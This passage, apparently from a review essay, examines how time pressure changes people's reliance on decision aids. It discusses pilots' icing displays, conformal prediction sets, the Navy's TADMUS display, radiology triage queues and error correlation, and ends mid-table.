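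They then rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 70.8 with a 4-second limit and 73.3 with a 15-second limit. The effect of the time limit was small, and most participants apparently still felt largely responsible for their decisions.

Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may lead to overreliance, but their results don't show this because they report how often people attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice. The only effect on attacks they report is from the type of scenario. People attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified cases, 60.3% of the morally difficult ones and 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones. A lower sense of responsibility might make people check advice less carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

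### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers have cited the same experiment for conclusions that seem opposite but can both be true. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence of harm from time pressure, because participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. If people accepted, for example, 60% of wrong recommendations with plenty of time and 50% in a hurry, they would rely on the aid less when hurried but still accept many of its mistakes.

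Getting advice also takes more time in some experiments than in others. Shaw and Nave's participants had to ask the chatbot for help, whereas the pathology experts saw the program's estimate on the same screen as the image. A deadline gives people a reason to use advice they can take in at a glance, but may discourage them from asking for advice and reading a long reply. The same hospital program could therefore have different effects depending on whether it marks scans automatically or radiologists have to open it first.

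Time pressure should increase reliance on an aid most among people who could work out the answer with enough time but not before the deadline. Someone who can find an easy target in a second has little reason to depend on an aid, even in a hurry, while someone who can't tell whether a review is fake may depend on one even with plenty of time.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow its advice, and time pressure did not significantly change either tendency. When participants already follow most of the advice, time pressure has less room to increase their reliance on it.

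In several of these experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. This lets researchers observe many responses to bad advice, but it would be unacceptable in most workplaces. Hurried people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time. At that rate, they would accept about 36 wrong answers in 100 consultations if half of the advice was wrong, but fewer than 4 if only 5% was. The second figure could be too low, because people who have learned that a machine is nearly always right may stop checking it.

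## When the machine preselects the options

A person who doesn't have time to consider every option may choose better if a machine removes some of them first. This preselection can leave the person more or less freedom. Suppose a program has processed a head scan that could show any of ten conditions. It can recommend a single action, such as calling the surgeon, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. It can offer an open list, which names the likeliest conditions but lets the radiologist report something else. Or it can offer a closed list that the radiologist has to pick from.

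Closed lists have a precedent in aviation. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, point out that pilots already fly with automated systems that prevent them from taking certain actions. Software also preselects options in high-stakes settings, for example when it nominates military targets.

### Telling pilots what to do about ice

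Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared recommending an action with giving information and leaving the choice to the person. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The location of the ice matters because lowering the nose, the usual way to recover from a wing stall, can make a tailplane stall worse. The simulator moved and shook like an iced aircraft, so pilots could partly feel what was wrong.

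Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied when the icing began, how familiar it was and whether the pilots used the autopilot.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and with unfamiliar icing. Across the two displays, pilots stalled 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, compared with 30% with no aid (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*).

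If the aid is right 70% of the time, these rates give an overall stall rate of (0.7 × 18) + (0.3 × 89), or about 39%, which is worse than flying without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. This is a rough estimate, because pilots might trust a more reliable aid more and so stall even more often when it is wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, add that a command may be better when a pilot has to react at once, even if it is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous. But a stall close to the ground is both urgent and very dangerous, so their advice supports either display. The experiment can't resolve this, since every pilot had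 to respond in flight with limited time.

### How far the aid goes towards deciding

In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, it made less difference whether the aid also recommended actions. Each aid gave one wrong diagnosis after many correct ones. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Of the 14 students with no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

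The differences between the aids were not significant, but only a large difference could have reached significance in groups this small. All three aids also named a single fault, so even the least automated one had preselected the diagnosis, which was the incorrect part.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. The students who spotted it spent longer on each reading. A hurried person could therefore go through all the right checks and still miss a contradiction.

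Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that wrong advice did the most harm to command-and-control decisions when the aid recommended one best decision. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people checked a diagnosis for longer when the aid would carry out the repair unless they vetoed it. But those people had a fixed interval in which to veto the repair, so they may have checked for longer because of the time available and not because of the kind of aid.

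### How a prediction set works

A single recommendation doesn't show which other answers the machine considered plausible. A prediction set is a list of every answer that the machine can't rule out, so it gets longer when the machine is less certain. The share of cases in which the list contains the right answer is its coverage. Developers can choose the coverage in advance with a method called conformal prediction. For 95% coverage, they do the following:

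1. Train a program to give every possible answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. Run it on new cases with known answers, and subtract the right answer's score from 1 in each case. A large result means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take one near the 95% point as the cutoff. With 99 cases, this is the 95th result.
4. For each future case, list every answer whose score is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

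Suppose the cutoff is 0.88, so an answer needs a score of at least 0.12. On a clear scan, the program scores a bleed at 0.97, so the list contains only that answer. On an unclear scan, it scores a bleed at 0.45, a tumor at 0.30, a calcium deposit at 0.15 and a normal brain at 0.10. The list then contains the first three.

The method works because a future case of the same kind, ranked with the 99 earlier ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of falling at or below the cutoff. The chance is the same even if the program is poor, but a poor program produces long lists.

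The 95% is an average, and coverage may differ widely between groups of patients. If 90 of 100 patients have common conditions with 97% coverage and the other 10 have rare conditions with 77% coverage, overall coverage is still 95%.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a person should best use a prediction set. If the program gives only a list of conditions for the unclear scan, for example, the radiologist cannot see that it scored a bleed three times as high as a calcium deposit. The radiologist may treat all three conditions as equally likely, or guess at an order the program could have supplied.

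### Open and closed lists in experiments

Straitouri's group proposed closed prediction sets, lists from which people must choose, in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022). Raising the coverage makes the lists less likely to omit the right answer, but it also makes them longer and the choice harder. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why the group did not let people choose an answer outside the list. With an open list, people do well only if they can tell when to look outside it.

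Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 people identify everyday objects and animals in distorted images, with 16 possible answers. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the program's top answer was right 84.8% of the time. Some people had to choose from a prediction set, a list of answers selected by the program, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at every competitive coverage setting.

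The researchers explain this with two counts from the open lists. People found the correct answer when it was missing from the list less often than they failed to give it when it was there. But the second count includes people who picked a wrong answer from the list, which can also happen with a closed list. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the explanation.

Open lists can still be better than no list. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects, judging the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the program's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. People who saw prediction sets were the most accurate in all three tasks.

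However, people often failed to pick the right answer from the list. In the emotion task, about 92% of the prediction sets contained the right answer, but people chose it only 59.1% of the time. The program's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting it.

#### Choosing one action after another

Preselection is harder when each decision changes the next one. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile. An AI agent scores the burning tiles, and the player can choose only from those that score close enough to the best one.

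The researchers tried about 40 settings for how close a score had to be. These ranged from making the player do what the agent would do to letting the player choose any burning tile. Because the range includes both extremes, the best setting can't do worse on average than the agent or the player alone, as long as future games are similar.

With the best setting, players did about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The score is close to a count of the tiles lost to fire, so the 30% gain means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. The 2.3% gain may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results. Still, people apparently improved on the choices of an agent that was much better at the game than they were.

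None of these experiments has a reported deadline for decisions. Cresswell and colleagues explicitly set no time limit for answers. They showed each picture in the object task for only 0.22 seconds, but that limits how much people can see, not how long they can think about it. In the wildfire game, the fire spreads only after the player has moved. The results show that narrowing the options can help, but not that it helps more when people are in a hurry.

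### When the right answer is missing

With a closed list, a person can be right only if the list contains the right answer and the person then picks it:

accuracy with a closed list = coverage × chance of picking the right answer when it is listed

If the list includes the right answer in 95% of cases, and the radiologist then picks it 90% of the time, the accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A radiologist who would get 80% right alone would do better with the list. But even a perfect radiologist could not get more than 95% right with it.

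Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the developers used. The coverage is no longer guaranteed and might fall to 80%. The same radiologist would then get only 72% right, which is worse than with no list. If the unfamiliar images also made the lists longer, and the radiologist picked the right answer only 80% of the time when it was listed, accuracy would fall to 64%.

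An open list gives the radiologist a chance to find a missing answer, but also a chance to leave the list when they shouldn't. Suppose the radiologist finds 30% of missing answers but picks listed ones 3 percentage points less often. The accuracy with an open list is then:

(coverage × chance of picking a listed answer) + ((1 − coverage) × chance of finding a missing one)

| Images | Coverage | Closed list | Open list |
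|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 95% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Unfamiliar, lists no longer than before | 80% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| Unfamiliar, with longer lists | 80% | 64.0% | 67.6% |

In the first two rows, the closed list is better when coverage is above about 91%, and the open list is better below that. The experiments by Straitouri's group therefore don't show that closed lists are better in general. Their program and participants worked on images of the same kind as those used to set the cutoff, and the group left other kinds to future work.

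*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) includes a test on unfamiliar images. The researchers aimed for 95% coverage on pictures with 1,000 possible labels, then altered some of the pictures with blur, frost or snow. Coverage on the altered pictures tended to be around 80%, and it stayed that high partly because the lists grew. For hard pictures, a typical list grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the type of alteration.

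They then asked 600 people to label some of these pictures with no help, the program's top answer, its top ten answers or an open prediction set. On normal pictures, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than those who saw the top answer or the top ten, and were sometimes less accurate. On altered pictures, the sets had some advantage, especially when they were short. But the sets' coverage on the altered pictures people saw was close to the original target, so the experiment shows little about how people cope when many sets leave out the right answer.

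### Whether fewer options leave more time for each

The main argument for preselection under time pressure is that it leaves more time for each remaining option. A radiologist with 30 seconds and ten possible conditions has 3 seconds for each. If a program cuts the list to three, the radiologist has 10 seconds for each. If every further look at the scan gives independent evidence, the typical error in judging each condition falls by about 45%. Preselection also addresses the problem of running out of time before reaching some of the options, which made weighted adding fail in the simulation by Payne and colleagues.

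The argument assumes that reading the list takes little time, that people spend the time they save on the remaining options, and that these include the right one. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Cresswell and colleagues found that people with prediction sets were fastest in two tasks, but people without help were fastest in the emotion task. Zhang and colleagues found that people with ten suggestions or a prediction set took slightly longer than those with one suggestion or none.

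There is better evidence that short lists make people more accurate. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that, except on easy images, people were more likely to pick the right answer when it was on a shorter list. But they had no deadline, so the improvement may not have come from having more time for each option. A shorter list also has fewer wrong answers to pick, so even someone who guesses will be right one time in three with three options, compared with one in ten with ten.

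The obvious objection to the third assumption is that a missing option is hard to notice. A pilot can sometimes feel something that conflicts with a wrong command, but a radiologist sees nothing on the screen to question when a diagnosis is missing. The radiologist has to think of the condition unprompted, which takes time, and someone in a hurry may stop as soon as one of the listed conditions seems good enough.

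People leave open lists at about the right rate. In the emotion task, they chose an answer from the prediction set 92% of the time, which matched its coverage. But they might have left it on the wrong occasions. Someone who left the list at random in 8 of 100 cases would abandon about seven lists that contained the right answer and fewer than one that didn't. The object task gives some reason for concern, because people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects that the program recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

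Defenders of closed lists can use this objection to argue that if people seldom notice a missing option, letting them choose outside the list gains little and gives them more chances to abandon a good option. This argument is strong when coverage is high and mistakes are about equally serious, but weak when the missing condition is deadly or when a doctor knows the right diagnosis and the program won't accept it.

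Designers can also show people what the machine excluded. In the wildfire game, excluded fires stay on the map but appear faded, so players can see which ones they are not allowed to choose. The researchers did not compare this with hiding the excluded fires, so it is unclear whether it helped. Showing the excluded options also works better on a small map than with hundreds of diagnoses, where reading them would use up the time the list was meant to save. As a compromise, designers could show only those that narrowly missed the cutoff or would be dangerous to overlook. If the program ranked the conditions without excluding any, the radiologist could still reach every one, but might run out of time before getting to the right one.

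An unusually long prediction set can be a warning. A radiologist who usually sees two or three conditions listed and now sees fifteen has reason to ignore the list and look at the scan afresh, or to ask for more time. But a program can also assign high confidence to the wrong conditions when an image is unfamiliar, and produce a short list that omits the right one.

A hospital can catch such failures only by comparing the lists with diagnoses that doctors confirm later. In 20 confirmed cases, lists with 95% coverage would omit the right diagnosis once on average, compared with four times for lists with 80% coverage. Collecting 20 cases of a rare condition could take months, and the radiologists would be using the faulty lists during that time.

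## When the machine decides what to show first

Prioritisation orders or highlights information without removing any. But if a radiologist has time to consider only three of ten ranked diagnoses, the ranking works much like a list of three, except that the other seven are still there if the first three look wrong.

People in a hurry skip some of the information anyway. Prioritisation replaces their improvised filter with one worked out in advance by designers who have time to study past cases. A program can also go through every item before the person starts reading. The dispatcher who chose a hospital with no free beds had read only the skill scores. A program could have checked all the scores first and put the zero for free beds at the top.

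The designed filter is likely to be better when its designers foresaw what would matter and the program can detect it. The person's own filter may be better in an unusual case, or when the person has information that the program lacks, for example that the patient has just fallen. Someone with enough time to read everything gains little from either filter.

### The Vincennes and the Stark

In July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had about three minutes to take in his staff's reports and decide what to do. The commander of the USS Stark had earlier made the opposite mistake. He held fire because he judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat, and dozens of his crew died. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision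 Making*, describe how the two events led the Navy to set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme.

A crew can seldom identify an attacker from one reading. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. An officer with complete data would combine about twelve clues like altitude for each aircraft and track how they change, often while watching several aircraft at once.

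Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced officers in early tests mixed up aircraft with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also stuck to their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of what they learned later.

### What the Navy's display showed

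The TADMUS researchers built a display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together whether to fire. Its main parts were:

- a priority list, which ranked the contacts (aircraft and ships that the sensors had detected) and gave the latest alert about each;
- a track history, which drew a contact's movements over time, along with the range of its weapons and of the ship's own;
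- a response manager, which showed planned actions, such as sending a warning, and the earliest and latest moment at which each would be effective;
- a basis for assessment, which listed the evidence for and against the program's current view of a contact, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept that view.

Each part addressed a mistake from the early tests. The track history showed whether an aircraft was descending, so officers didn't have to remember its previous altitude. The response manager was added because most recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time. The priority list was meant to stop officers from overlooking one dangerous contact while dealing with another.

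The designers chose not to filter the data. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that officers who tried earlier versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. A display that showed only "engage" would also make officers work backwards from the command to the reasons for it, which takes time. The designers therefore mostly showed the situation and left the action to the officers, as the status display did for pilots in icy conditions.

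The display ranked the contacts and labelled each one a threat or a non-threat, and the response manager prompted officers to act. An officer who relied on the ranking could easily miss a dangerous contact near the bottom of the list. After trying the display, officers asked for a longer list and for the power to override the program's priorities and threat assessments.

### How well the display worked

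Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with only its usual equipment and two with the new display added. The scenarios presented a large number of contacts, many of them ambiguous, in a short time.

At set moments, the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats.

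Teams with the display exchanged less sensor information by voice, and fewer of their clarifying messages were about a contact's speed, altitude or identity. But the researchers found no difference in clarifying messages overall, which made up about a fifth of all messages. The detailed results therefore only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the display significantly reduced messages to clarify the situation.

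This is promising evidence from realistic work, but only eight teams took part. They used the whole display at once, so the test can't show whether the ranking helped or whether all the benefit came from the track history. Every scenario was hurried, so the test also can't show whether the display helps more when time is short.

The biggest gap is that the researchers did not report how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, the mistake made on the Vincennes. They counted defensive actions against real threats, but a display that made officers more suspicious of everything could also have improved that score. Teams with the display did not issue more warnings or aim their radar at more contacts, which is some evidence against this explanation, but these actions are a poor substitute for a count of wrongful attacks.

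### Moving urgent scans up a queue

Hospitals prioritise scans to decide which one a radiologist should read next. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 AI programs that flag suspicious scans for early reading, according to Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*.

Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and one of them shows a bleed. If the scans are in random order, the one with the bleed waits between 0 and 54 minutes, or 27 on average. Now suppose a program moves suspicious scans to the front. It detects 90% of bleeds but also flags two harmless scans.

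If the program catches the bleed, that scan is one of three at the front and waits 0, 6 or 12 minutes, or 6 on average. If the program misses it, the scan comes somewhere behind the two false alarms and waits 33 minutes on average. The overall average is:

(0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 33) = 8.7 minutes

The radiologist reads no faster than before, so the total waiting time for the ten scans stays the same. Any waiting time cut from the flagged scans is added to the others. If one of the others shows a second emergency, of a kind the program doesn't look for, that scan may wait longer than it would have without the program.

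| Scan | Average wait in random order | Average wait with the program |
|---|---|---|
| The bleed | 27 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Each false alarm | 27 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| The second emergency | 27 minutes | 35.7 minutes |
| Each remaining scan | 27 minutes | 35.7 minutes |

The second emergency now waits almost nine minutes longer, while two harmless scans go to the front of the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA found the same problem in simulations of a radiologist reading brain scans. When programs flagged blocked arteries and one type of bleeding, patients with those conditions waited less, but those with another dangerous type of bleeding waited considerably longer. The researchers have not yet been able to check these simulations against hospital records.

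In the same simulations, interrupting the current scan to read a flagged one saved the flagged patients about 25% more time than finishing the current scan first. But the model assumes the radiologist can return to the interrupted scan without losing any time or concentration, which is unlikely.

The benefit also depends on how long the queue is. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled a clinic with one radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan. They report that a program saves patients with the target condition about 2 minutes when scans fill 30% of the radiologist's time, and about an hour when they fill 80%. The second figure looks too high, because the standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 40 minutes without a program. But the general pattern makes sense, since flagging a scan saves little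 time when few scans are ahead of it.

*Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study of cancer patients whose scans happened to show a blood clot in the lung. Using AI to prioritise scans cut the typical time to a report from several days to 91 minutes. The paper also cites a smaller fall, from 75 to 69 minutes, for brain bleeds in emergency departments, where doctors already read scans quickly.

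### Whether patients benefit

A faster report helps a patient only if the next step also happens sooner. The best test of this is *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. A program moved suspicious X-rays up the queue on randomly chosen days and left the order alone on the others. Radiologists could see the program's markings on the images every day, so the trial isolated the effect of the ordering.

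Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, which was not a significant difference. Patients did not start treatment sooner either.

The researchers think the hospitals had too little capacity to act on the earlier reports. In a previous, smaller study, some of the same researchers had staff report X-rays immediately and send patients for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days. In the trial, hospitals did only 172 CT scans on the same day as the X-ray.

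Stroke treatment follows the scan much more closely. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 243 patients at four Houston hospitals who had a clot removed from a brain artery. The hospitals switched on AI alerts one after another, in a mostly random order. With the alerts, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner, but patients were no more likely to regain their independence.

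The share of patients who died also fell, from 31% to 13%. That is a much larger drop than would be expected from saving 11 minutes, and the comparison did not adjust for differences between the groups, such as the slightly healthier-looking first scans of patients treated after the change. The alerts also came with a phone app that let the team view images and exchange messages, so better communication may explain part of the time saving.

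Many other studies only compare a hospital before and after it introduced a program. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* found that the average time to report a stroke scan fell from 31 minutes to 22, but patients did not receive treatment any sooner. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, did find faster treatment, but one of the researchers works for the software's maker. Hospitals are also always trying to treat strokes faster, so treatment times might have improved without the software.

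Programs can rank patients, not only scans. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 emergency patients to an AI triage system or one of two standard ones. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI system than with one of the standard systems, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. These effects would be extraordinary for a change in how a hospital sorts its patients. They come from a single author, so other hospitals should try to reproduce them before anyone relies on them.

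Ambulance crews also have to keep track of what their colleagues know. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*. The clinicians thought AI could improve triage and coordination, but worried that it would be unreliable, slow them down or disrupt the shared understanding that lets a team work together. For example, a program that showed a paramedic one warning and the dispatcher another could leave them with different ideas of what was most urgent.

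The interviews show only what clinicians expect to happen. The paper also cites a simulation in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. This suggests they need more help remembering facts than following familiar steps. But the Navy's officers also often forgot planned actions, so the most useful kind of help may depend on how well people have practised the task.

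### Too many alarms

Highlighting stops working if the machine highlights too much. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time, but nothing in the control room showed them that a valve had stuck open.

Even an accurate program produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a program detects 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 11% of scans without one, the rates that Thompson and colleagues used. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 99, so about half of its alarms are right. If only 10 scans show a bleed, it correctly flags 9 or 10 and wrongly flags 109, so about 8% of its alarms are right.

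In the example with ten scans, the average wait for the bleed follows a simple formula:

average wait in minutes = (3 × number of false alarms) + (27 × share of bleeds missed)

Each false alarm adds 3 minutes, and with eight of them the wait is 26.7 minutes, almost as long as with no program. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the program less sensitive, but then it misses more bleeds. With one false alarm and 80% detection, the average wait is 8.4 minutes, slightly better than the original 8.7. But the share of bleeds sent to the back of the queue, where they wait about half an hour, doubles from 10% to 20%, so a hospital that looks only at the average could choose the more dangerous setting.

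False alarms can also change how people respond to correct ones. Woznitza and colleagues warn that radiologists may stop trusting a program that often "cries wolf". They reviewed X-rays on which the program and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding. The program had flagged a possible nodule, a small spot that can be an early cancer, about 7,100 times on these X-rays, and reviewers judged 18% of those flags correct. The share of correct flags may be higher across all X-rays, since the review concentrated on disagreements.

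Radiology staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. But in 53 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the program had flagged something on an X-ray that the report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both the program and the report found something abnormal. The researchers knew of only a few clear mistakes in the reports, so many of these cancers may have been very hard to see. Still, quickly dismissing a correct alarm can delay a diagnosis.

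### Showing reasons and contrary evidence

A program could help people judge its alarms by displaying the reasons for them. In Tatasciore and Loft's uncrewed-vehicle experiment, displaying reasons improved accuracy but did not offset the effects of time pressure. The workload also felt heavier under time pressure, and the extra information made people trust the automation more.

Giving reasons can still help people in a hurry. Suppose time pressure lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% without reasons, and from 86% to 76% with them. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points either way, but hurried people are still more accurate with the reasons. The increase in trust is more worrying, because it could lead people to check less carefully.

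The Navy's display also listed evidence against the program's own assessment. Its designers hoped this would stop officers from settling on an early judgement and noticing only what confirmed it. It might also help hurried people who concentrate on signs of danger. For example, an officer worried about an approaching aircraft that is not answering the radio would also see that it is flying at an airliner's usual height, and that calling it a threat means assuming it carries a weapon.

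There is little direct evidence that this works. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, who became less biased toward confirming their first view when a display made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were. But the TADMUS test did not measure bias or evaluate the list of evidence separately. Officers mostly used the parts of the display they could read at a glance. They said the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it, so they may be less likely to read it when they are rushed.

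Designers could put the strongest piece of contrary evidence next to the word "threat", so an officer would see it without opening a list. They would have to do the same for contacts labelled harmless. Otherwise the display might prevent another mistaken shootdown like the Vincennes's but lead to another missed attack like the Stark's. A fair test would include both attackers and airliners and count the mistakes made with each. If crews only held fire more often against both, the contrary evidence would have made them more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

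## When the machine gives an independent analysis

An independent analysis lets a radiologist check their reading of a scan against a program's. But the check only helps if the program tends to be right about the scans the radiologist misreads.

### Separate errors

Two separate sources can still err on the same cases. A program that learned from radiologists' reports may overlook the same small bleeds they do. The program and the radiologist may also be working from the same blurred image. The check is fully independent only if the program is no more likely to err on scans the radiologist gets wrong than on other scans.

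Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge whether a scan shows a bleed, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. If the radiologist instead sees the program's answer first and accepts 80% of its wrong answers, both are wrong in 8% of cases.

Errors can also overlap when neither has seen the other's answer. If *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, then:

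share of cases where both are wrong = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent. With equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means they always fall on the same cases. The table uses error rates of 10%.

| Correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
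| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A radiologist who assumes that the machine's errors are independent of their own will trust agreement too much if the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the answers they agree on are wrong five times as often as the radiologist expects.

When a radiologist and a program disagree about whether a scan is abnormal, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If each is wrong on 10 scans in 100 and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 scans, and each will be right on 9 of those. The radiologist will still make about 10 mistakes by always keeping their own answer, always adopting the program's or tossing a coin. If a second look settles 14 of the 18 disagreements correctly, the total falls to 5. A radiologist with no time for a second look is warned of a possible mistake but has no reliable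 way to correct it.

### Seeing the advice before or after

Researchers have cited the luggage-screening study with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds for opposite conclusions. Participants worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the bag. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the bag and then made a final decision.

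The shorter time limit worsened performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came second. This suggests that advice offsets time pressure better if people look for themselves first, although the evidence would be stronger if one experiment had compared both orders. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

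One possible reason the order matters is that people search less carefully once they have an answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 people uncover each X-ray with a mouse to record how much of it they inspected. Half of the time, they first saw a recommendation that was right in 85% of cases. The aid lowered performance overall. People given 5 seconds also uncovered less of the weapon-free bags than people given 10 seconds.

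*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) reports that in a simulated medical search task, an aid reduced the harm from time pressure, but people searched less and never performed as well as the aid itself. People who search less have less evidence of their own, so their agreement with the aid is a weaker check on it.

People may not stand by their first answer even when it is right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. The photos disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered alone, then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and answered again with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

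The system's verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% and helped most when people had seen the photos for only two seconds. But when the system was wrong, many people gave up a correct first answer. Accuracy on those pairs fell 44% from its original level after two seconds of viewing and 31% after ten. The difference between the time limits was not significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition.

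The experiment also shows how people and an automated system can make errors on the same cases. Hua and colleagues made the system fail on pairs that had been hard for a real algorithm to classify. Their results imply that people working alone got about 45% of those pairs right, compared with about 67% of the others. People and the system were therefore both wrong in about 4% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been below 3%. There were only six such pairs, so the experiment illustrates the overlap but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

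#### What the order costs in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* measured speed as well as accuracy. Participants played doctors and solved a logic puzzle to choose a medicine for each alien patient. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the AI's advice came after their first answer.

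In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without the timer. After working with the timer, they kept up the faster pace in shifts without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people therefore each worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without the timer.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
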